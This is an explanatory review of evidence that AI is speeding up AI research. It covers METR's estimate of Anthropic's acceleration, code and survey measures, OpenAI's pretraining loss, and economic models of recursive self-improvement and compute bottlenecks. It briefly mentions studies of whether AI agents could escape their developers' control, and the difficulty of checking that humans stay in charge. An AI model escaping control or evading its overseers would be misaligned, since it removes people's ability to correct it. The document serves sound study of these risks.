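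The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that three of the four capability metrics it examined had accelerated, apparently when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024. METR's baseline period runs to October 2025, so it already includes much of that faster progress. A comparison with 2023 might give a larger factor, but it would combine the effect of AI doing research, which is at issue here, with the effect of a new training method.

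METR's estimate of AI's contribution is more tentative. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, while other factors probably had more to do with the speed-up in late 2025. If AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9 in Anthropic's 1.9-times rate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This removes the most obvious rival explanation, but better ideas from people or a larger staff would also raise the rate.

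Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind it. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and let METR disclose that material had been removed and whether any findings depended on it. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would therefore have let other people argue about the number, but might not have settled it.

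Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Its public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it said exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. A doubling matters in Anthropic's safety policy, so readers of the public report would have wanted to know how close the estimate was to two. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

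### From faster progress to faster researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

In this argument, a model's capability is the product of the compute used to train it and the efficiency of the methods, which Anthropic has called "compute multipliers". Both grow over time, and researchers mainly affect the efficiency. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If the total is to double from two units to four while compute still supplies only one, better methods have to supply three, triple their earlier contribution. If methods used to contribute two thirds of the growth, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast.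 Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. If experiment compute grows only as it would have anyway, researchers must work four to nine times as fast to double or triple the rate of discovery. Cotra raises this to about ten times, arguing that the easier discoveries will already have been made after months of faster progress. A tenfold speedup here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because a larger group would have to coordinate.

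These estimates are calculated from assumptions, and their size comes mostly from squaring the speed-up in discovery. If labour counted for 55% and compute for 45%, a threefold speed-up in discovery would need researchers to work about 7.4 times as fast instead of nine. The calculation also takes METR's doubling as given. With a factor of 1.4 instead of two, the same steps would lead to much smaller numbers. Cotra's argument does establish that a modest acceleration factor for a company is compatible with a drastic change in how its staff work.

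### What eight times as much code is worth

Another approach is to measure what researchers produce. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined the size of the overstatement but stresses that the conclusion is personal and that colleagues disagree (Kwa, 2026).

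Kwa's simplest model, a standard one in economics known as Cobb–Douglas, has two inputs, code and everything else a researcher does:

research output = (code)^a × (everything else)^(1 − a)

Here a is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold, the new code is as good as the old, and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

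Code and thinking might not combine in this way. More of one may be useless without more of the other, or either may substitute for the other. Kwa tried a more general model with an extra parameter for this, the elasticity of substitution, and the result hardly changed. The gain in research is about 2.7 times at an elasticity of 0.5, where the two are fairly strong complements, and 2.9 times at an elasticity of 2. The larger difference is in how researchers spend their time. At 0.5, coding drops from half their time to about 17%, so AI must make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for them to produce eight times the code. At 2, coding rises to about 83% of their time, and each hour need be only 4.8 times as productive.

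The eightfold figure also rules out the extreme case in which research needs code and other work in strictly fixed proportions. In that case, AI could at most free the half of the week that people spent on coding. They would then do twice as much other work and need twice as much code, so they would have no use for eight times as much.

The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote more lines on tasks where they were allowed AI. The ten developers who had tasks of both kinds wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when allowed AI. Dividing by a central value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person to about 4.4 times, and the gain in research to about 2.1 times. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more of the rise than this. Code per person was 2.5 times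 the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it. It more than tripled over the next two quarters, though the newer models' code did not seem much wordier.

Some of the extra code may also have little value. Kwa reports that people at METR now generate plenty of code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. His colleague Nate Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the real increase is only about two and a half times and the argument fails. By Kwa's formula, that increase would make research only about 1.6 times as productive. The argument has other possible weaknesses. AI may help most with low-stakes code, and people may code more because it has become fun, which would break the assumption that they divide their time sensibly. The eightfold figure is also an average over contributors, so a few very prolific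 ones could raise it.

Kwa estimates that coding agents alone make researchers about 2.5 times as fast, and probably more than twice as fast. That seems a little high given how many of the corrections lower the estimate, though it excludes any help AI gives with the other half of the job. It also measures how fast researchers work, not how fast research progresses. To convert one to the other, Kwa uses the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's weights of 55% for labour and 45% for compute. With those weights, researchers who work 2.83 times as fast speed up R&D by 1.77 times, and they would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double its speed. That fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI, if 1.77 counts as well short.

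### Asking the staff

An easier method is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic asked them to consider only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which helps keep barely useful work out of the estimate. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

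Fourfold gains for researchers would have sped up R&D by a factor of about 2.1 in March under Greenblatt's weights, but Anthropic put the speedup well below two the next month. Either the staff overestimated their gains, or their work matters less to the pace of research than the weights imply.

There is good reason to suspect that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. METR's early-2025 trial randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each task done by experienced open-source developers. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Part of the slowdown came from unfamiliarity with the tools, which can't be true of Anthropic's staff, and the tools have since improved enormously, so the slowdown is poor evidence about 2026. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is better evidence, because a stronger model doesn't obviously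 make people better at guessing how long a job would have taken without it.

Surveys can also be weak evidence because of how they are designed and scored. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence, citing its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

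Self-reported gains from AI have risen quickly. In late 2025, Anthropic's heaviest users of AI reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x, though the forum user wunan, who passed on these figures, did not believe them at all. By the autumn of 2026, informal reports from staff using internal models had reached about 12x. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the tenfold estimate. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the estimate depends on a chain of assumptions, and self-reports have been wrong before. The upward trend in the reports is more believable than their size, provided the company asks similar people the same question each time.

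### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The second company to provide evidence was OpenAI, whose chief scientist published figures on its base models on 22 November. Pretraining is the large run in which a model learns to predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts, and it is low when the model gave high probability to the text that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what people value in modern AI comes from this predictive skill, and proposes that developers all use the loss, or an equivalent measure called perplexity, to compare their models.

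METR analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). OpenAI had tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its codebase that it had kept out of their training. METR fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, the decline would be expected to slow.

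The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope is so shallow, so it should not be read as an acceleration factor of seven. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, but had barely lower loss. OpenAI was making its progress in the later stages of training. Loss therefore missed most of the progress between 2023 and 2025, which makes the earlier slope a poor baseline for progress in 2026.

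The shallow slope also suggests an explanation that does not depend on help from AI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model of about March 2026 in similar terms, and its date matches the bend in METR's graph. The company would also have had enough spare compute for several further steps in quick succession. gw does not insist that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. The hypothesis is strong, and if it is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. A few more models should be enough to test this.

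The data are also in doubt. The held-out text is a small sample, as OpenAI admits, and Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. GPT-4o splits text into pieces differently from GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for that. Comparing one company's loss with another's is harder still. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, shows that Anthropic's curve also falls over time. But Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

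Two broader measures, the Epoch index and METR's own index of model capability, showed no such break. METR's staff proposed a reason in a research note of 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer output before they answer, so a better base model may not improve scores evenly. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says that the note had less review than its usual work. The loss data show that something changed at OpenAI in early 2026, but until someone tests the hypothesis, it remains unclear what changed and how much it matters for capability.

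### Models that outsiders cannot see

Most public tests cover public models, but companies speed up their research with the models they use internally, which may be better. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an internal model that was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and that the company did not intend to release. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on it, notes that this model scored only 1.5 points higher on AECI, about a month of progress, but did much better on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The commentary suggests that the company built the model for a particular purpose and left out many general skills. If so, a general index would understate the capabilities of the models that matter most for automated research, and could mislead even an assessor who had every internal score.

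Leaving out models can also change the estimated acceleration factor. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR added recent internal models. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single step in an otherwise steady trend, but the internal models made that argument much harder to maintain. Companies can also run a model on far more compute than an ordinary customer would pay for, so the same model may achieve more inside the company than it does for customers.

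METR's *Progress Report* (2026) shows that outside evaluators can get access to AI companies' internal models. Between March and June 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information on how the companies used them, to study whether AI agents could escape their developers' control. For the acceleration assessment, however, METR saw internal benchmark scores but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. No outside group has published a comparable assessment of acceleration at the other three companies, so the most detailed estimate of how fast AI is speeding up AI research covers only one company.

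### Records an outside assessor would need

Much of the necessary material already exists. Anthropic gave METR data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model. An earlier METR document, the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, mentions internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. To check a claim about automation or speed, an assessor would want at least these:

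- A random sample of R&D tasks, with a note of who chose each one, who did it, who checked it and how long the checking took. This would give an automation share at each level of supervision, and would show which steps still stop without a person.
- Scores for every model, released or not, on tests that have stayed the same, with the date on which staff first used the model and the compute spent on each answer.
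- Training compute, experiment compute and headcount for each quarter. Without these, nobody can separate AI's contribution from the effect of more chips or more people.
- Merged code sorted into research and product work, with a record of how much of it the company later deleted or rewrote.
- Survey questions exactly as staff saw them, with every response and non-response, and some randomised tasks to show how far people misjudge their own speed.
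- Forecasts that the company made before it knew the results, so that an assessor can see whether its picture of its own progress has been reliable.

To find out whether people are still in charge, an assessor would also have to test whether reviewers understand the work they approve, because the assessor can't tell that from approval logs.

Companies have a fair reason not to publish some of this, since a rival could learn from it which methods work. But this does not rule out showing the same records to a second assessor. If two groups worked separately from the full data and reached similar estimates, outsiders would have reason to trust the result even if they could not see how it was derived. Mowshowitz supports the more forceful step of having the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

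## Working out whether gains would produce further gains

An AI could do all the work on its successor and still make slower and slower progress if the difficulty of making new discoveries grew faster than its ability to make them. Bostrom and Benthall disagreed about recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, and economists have since restated the question in a form that data can help answer.

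The simplest model counts generations. Suppose people make one improvement to an AI, of size 1, and the improved AI finds a further gain of size r. That gain leads to another of size r², and so on:

total gain = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …

If each gain is 0.7 times the one before (r = 0.7), the gains after the first are 0.7, 0.49, 0.34 and so on, as multiples of the first. The total approaches 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 times the first gain, and never exceeds that even if the loop runs forever without people. At r = 1.2, every gain is larger than the one before. The total is about 26 times the first gain after ten gains and 187 times after twenty, and it keeps growing.

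A ratio below one can still produce a large total gain. At 0.9, the total is ten times the first gain. The model leaves out how long a generation takes, and it assumes that r stays constant, which is unlikely if discoveries get harder to find.

### Returns to software research

In this literature, "software" means everything except more compute that improves AI, including algorithms and training data. The returns to software research are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the work done so far, so 200 people working for one year add as much as 100 people working for two. If doubling that total makes software four times as efficient, which is two doublings, the returns are 2. Economists often call this number r too, but it differs from the ratio between generations.

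Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With returns of exactly 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last. The doubled workforce finishes it in the same time, so progress continues at a steady exponential rate. With returns of 2, each doubling takes only about 1.4 times as much work as the last, so the doubled workforce finishes it in about 71% of the time the last one took. With returns of 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, and therefore twice as long.

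Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a policy paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, derive the same condition from a standard equation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The growth rate of software quality is proportional to E^λ/A^β, where A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises as software improves only if λ/β, the returns to research, is greater than one. In the past, when people did the research and their numbers grew steadily, software should have grown λ/β times as fast as the workforce, so researchers can estimate the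 returns from historical data.

Full automation matters in this argument because it makes the workforce grow as fast as the software. If people still did an essential part of the work, doubling the number of AI researchers would not double the research. But full automation does not guarantee that the returns are above one.

### Forethought's estimates

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, made the most detailed attempt to put a number on the returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Each time the number of researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. They then adjust this figure for the ways in which a fully automated laboratory would differ:

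| Reason for the adjustment | Estimated returns |
|---|---|
| None: the computer-vision data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| The data leave out improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer find easy improvements at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns will probably get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

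The result is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. It also depends a lot on judgement. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. With every other step unchanged, using 1.7 would have given a final estimate of about 1.0, and using 2.5 would have given about 1.5.

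They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. The 60% follows almost entirely from the range, because they spread probability evenly over it on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% of the probability above one. The 60% is a fair expression of their uncertainty, but it is not a measured frequency.

Returns above one do not necessarily mean rapid acceleration. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software takes longer or shorter than the last by this factor:

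2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r stands for the returns, and p reflects how well research divides among many workers and how far thinking can substitute for experiments. Under their central assumptions, p is 0.3. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, so the doublings barely speed up.

In Davidson and Houlden's central case, most of the speed comes from the moment when full automation begins. They imagine replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, and expect this to make software progress about eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. The returns determine whether progress stays that fast. In the model, returns fall steadily as software approaches its ultimate limits, which they put 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. Returns that start at 1.2 drop below one after a sixth of that distance.

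Taking all this together, they estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. They write that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted".

Newer estimates are a little higher. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. For two of the three, the 90% interval includes values below one. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures and calculate that, if there were no other obstacles, the pace of progress after full automation would increase tenfold in about 17 months.

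That calculation uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to believe because, as the same paper points out, researchers who work in parallel tend to duplicate each other's efforts. If the returns stay the same but λ is instead Davidson and Houlden's 0.3, the tenfold increase would take about six years and require software to become roughly a trillion times as efficient. People who agree on the returns can therefore still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion would take months or years.

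All these estimates also come from years in which compute was growing quickly. Some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from the extra chips, in which case returns would be lower with a fixed supply of chips. On the other hand, most estimates could understate returns because they leave out improvements made after pretraining, which have become a large part of AI progress.

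### The condition while people still do some of the work

Full automation isn't strictly necessary for progress to feed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the point at which AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. It multiplies three quantities:

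(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is essentially the λ/β of the earlier model. The other two terms are included because a better algorithm may add little to capability, and a more capable model may add little to research. The earlier derivation assumes that, under full automation, labour grows in step with software.

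Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how close AI is to the threshold. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reported gains among AI engineers. If both numbers are right, the feedback is about three fifths as strong as it would have to be. That corresponds roughly to r = 0.6 in the generation model, where the total gains are two and a half times the first one.

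The 9% figure is weak because engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them. It also averages over a period when the effect seems to have been growing. In a METR (2026) note, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if the condition held, it might not hold for long. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute use to a tenth reduces the total from 100 units to 55. A second tenfold cut reduces the total only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because a component is already near its ceiling.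 For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can never become more than twice as fast on that chip.

They also describe a loop that Davidson and Houlden leave out by holding compute fixed. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which produce better AI. This loop's strength adds to the software loop's, so the two together could cross the threshold when neither would alone. The loop through money would be slower than the software loop because it requires building data centres.

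### Burtsev's reproduction number

In epidemiology, an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies a similar test to gains in AI capability:

R = χa/σ

- a is the recursive gain: the proportional increase in research productivity from each extra unit of AI capability, if none of the benefit got lost on the way.
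- χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, integration, training and deployment and so reaches the successor model. Burtsev calls it operational closure.
- σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder with each extra unit of capability.

A small extra gain in capability leads to a larger one later if R is greater than one, but its effect fades if R is less than one.

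Suppose a = 3 and σ = 2. If half the potential gain gets through, χ is 0.5 and R is 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75, so gains fade. If better testing and faster integration let the laboratory use more of what its AI produces, raising χ to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and gains amplify, even though the models are no cleverer and research is no easier.

Operational closure is different from a closed loop. A laboratory whose loop is open, with people taking part in every cycle, can still have a high χ and amplify its own gains if those people review and adopt AI's contributions efficiently. A fully autonomous system can have a low χ if most of its ideas fail when tested, in which case its gains can die out.

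How quickly the gains amplify is a separate matter. Burtsev adds v, the current speed of progress, and τ (tau), the delay before an improvement comes back as better research. When R is close to one, a small extra gain grows at roughly this rate:

growth rate ≈ vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

With v = 1 and a delay of 0.5, the extra gain in the second case grows at 0.4 / 2.2, or about 0.18 per unit of time (solving the full equation gives about 0.19), so it takes nearly four units of time to double. Without the delay it would grow at 0.4, more than twice as fast. These rates apply only to the extra gain, since total capability is also rising for other reasons.

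### What follows from the model

Fast progress does not prove self-amplification. The speed v does not appear in the formula for R, because faster research brings both the benefits and the harder problems sooner. A company that doubles its rate of progress by hiring more people and buying more chips may leave R unchanged. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast as before therefore cannot show by itself that R has passed one. Even a reliable estimate of AI's share of the speed-up would not settle the question, since AI might help a lot without each gain leading to a bigger one.

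Self-amplification can also begin without anyone noticing, because the growth rate is zero when R equals one and rises smoothly as R increases. If R were 1.02 in the example above, an extra gain would take about 35 units of time to double, which is too slow to detect in noisy benchmark scores. A laboratory that watched only for a sudden jump in capability would miss the start of self-amplification.

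The delay then limits the growth rate to at most ln(R)/τ, about 0.36 in the example, however much a laboratory increases its research effort. To grow faster, the laboratory would have to raise R or shorten the delay between an improvement and its use in the next round of research.

Amplification can end without intervention. In Burtsev's main scenarios, research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve. With a = 3 and χ = 0.8, R falls below one once σ exceeds 2.4. A new architecture or training method could then make research easier again and start another burst.

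Even feedback that never amplifies can matter, because the capability gained remains. Burtsev simulates a baseline in which AI gives no help with research and reaches a level labelled superintelligence after 96 years. Weak feedback, with R below one throughout, shortens this to 74 years. With the strongest feedback, the interval between artificial general intelligence (broad competence across many kinds of task) and superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. Burtsev chose the inputs to show different kinds of behaviour, so none of these figures is a forecast.

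The model also covers several laboratories at once. For example, with two identical laboratories, each unit of gain at one might produce 0.7 units of further gain there and 0.4 units at the other, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory would amplify its gains alone, but together they produce 1.1 units of further gain from each unit, so the gains grow. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories that share their advances freely go from general intelligence to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three secretive ones take 6.1 years despite putting in more research effort.

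This result complicates oversight, because an inspector could check every company separately, correctly find that none has a self-amplifying process, and miss one that spans the industry. Secrecy isn't necessarily safer, since a secretive company may have a higher R of its own, which outsiders would find harder to notice.

### Ord on the most explosive cases

In many economic models, returns that stay above one make software infinitely good by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody expects software to become infinitely good, but the curve suggests that progress would become extremely fast before something stopped it. Ord shows that this conclusion depends on assuming continuous feedback, in which each improvement instantly helps with the next.

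Each round of improvement takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. If it never falls below, say, a month, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, however quickly the gains grow. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff modelled AI researchers who repeatedly double the speed of their own computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

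Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could shrink like this, since training AI models and building chip factories take some minimum time. Growth would more likely be faster than exponential for a while, without approaching a vertical asymptote. Ord finds it plausible that progress would start at the exponential rate set by human researchers and accelerate as AI shortens the generation time. It would then settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

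Burtsev's delay and Ord's generation time play much the same role in their models, and both models imply that shortening the cycle matters as much as making each gain larger. Burtsev's R and the condition from Cunningham and colleagues describe the present moment, whereas Ord asks about the whole future course of the process. Ord argues that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period without strong assumptions about what happens afterwards, so a value above one is only limited evidence for an explosion. This is consistent with Burtsev's model, in which R can fall back below one.

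The choice of scale is a further difficulty, because AI capability can appear to accelerate on one reasonable scale and grow steadily on another. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a fairly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

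Whether a singularity occurs may not be the most important question for safety. Ord points out that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the same dangers.

### Inputs that nobody has measured well

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns the effect of a more capable model on the pace of research, which is Burtsev's *a* and the middle term in the condition from Cunningham and colleagues. Surveys and benchmarks give only indirect evidence of this effect. A swap test that gave some research teams an older model and others a newer one would be more direct. Burtsev has no direct estimates of χ or σ either.

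The speed of past software progress is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which the compute needed for a given capability falls 3.5-fold a year and another in which it falls tenfold, both covering all stages of training. They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, so using the second estimate instead of the first would nearly double the return and could move it from well below one to above one.

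Research effort is no easier to measure. Estimates suggest that staff at the leading companies grow two- to threefold a year, but they count employees, not researchers. Ho and Whitfill had to use the number of people publishing papers in a field as a proxy. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the compute that companies use to run AI as a researcher, although this input would grow most as automation proceeds. It is also unclear how far AI labour can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

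Companies could easily supply some of the missing numbers. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times, which they could get from their own development schedules. Burtsev assumes a delay of six months. The transfer of gains between laboratories is harder to measure, because no company can see how much its rivals learn from its work. Burtsev's figures for this transfer are only illustrative.

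## Judging what could slow or stop the loop

AI research takes both thinking and experiments, and automation directly supplies only the thinking. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen mostly argue that progress would be limited by something AI cannot easily multiply, such as chips, human judgement, training time or good data. Some obstacles would stop progress from accelerating, but others would only cap its pace, and a cap at 30 times today's pace would still be a concern.

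### Compute for experiments

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 at today's level. Compute and labour have equal weight, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one can substitute for the other. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with compute fixed at today's level, the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). That ceiling is 2 times today's pace when ρ is −1, and 32 times when ρ is −0.2.

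| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch argued that at this value, a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

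Forethought replies that factories are a poor guide. In the manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands or millions. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of, which brings ρ closer to zero. Forethought also finds a ceiling of six implausibly low, since unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, and stop failing ones early.

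These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but Forethought's own range of −0.2 to 0 is an educated guess. Forethought says that where the value falls in this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to understate the difference, because once labour has grown 1,000-fold, the pace at 0 is already three times the pace at −0.2.

Data from AI companies would be better than data from factories. If a company can easily replace staff with chips, it will buy many more chips per employee when chips get cheaper relative to wages. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tests for this pattern using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below one when ρ is negative. Compute had become far cheaper relative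 to wages, and the companies had bought so much more of it that the estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, labour readily replaces compute and there is no ceiling.

Another version of the estimate counts experiments close in size to the largest models, instead of raw compute. The largest models had grown faster than compute got cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when something they can't replace gets more expensive. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

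The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, which is one of the two inputs in the second version. They also had to estimate many of the wages from job adverts and salary websites. Both later worked on the economics paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the results inconclusive. That paper suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also argue, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that new experiments would help more than further argument over existing data.

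Forethought partly answers the second version. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer frontier-sized experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, which rapid growth in staff could have hidden.

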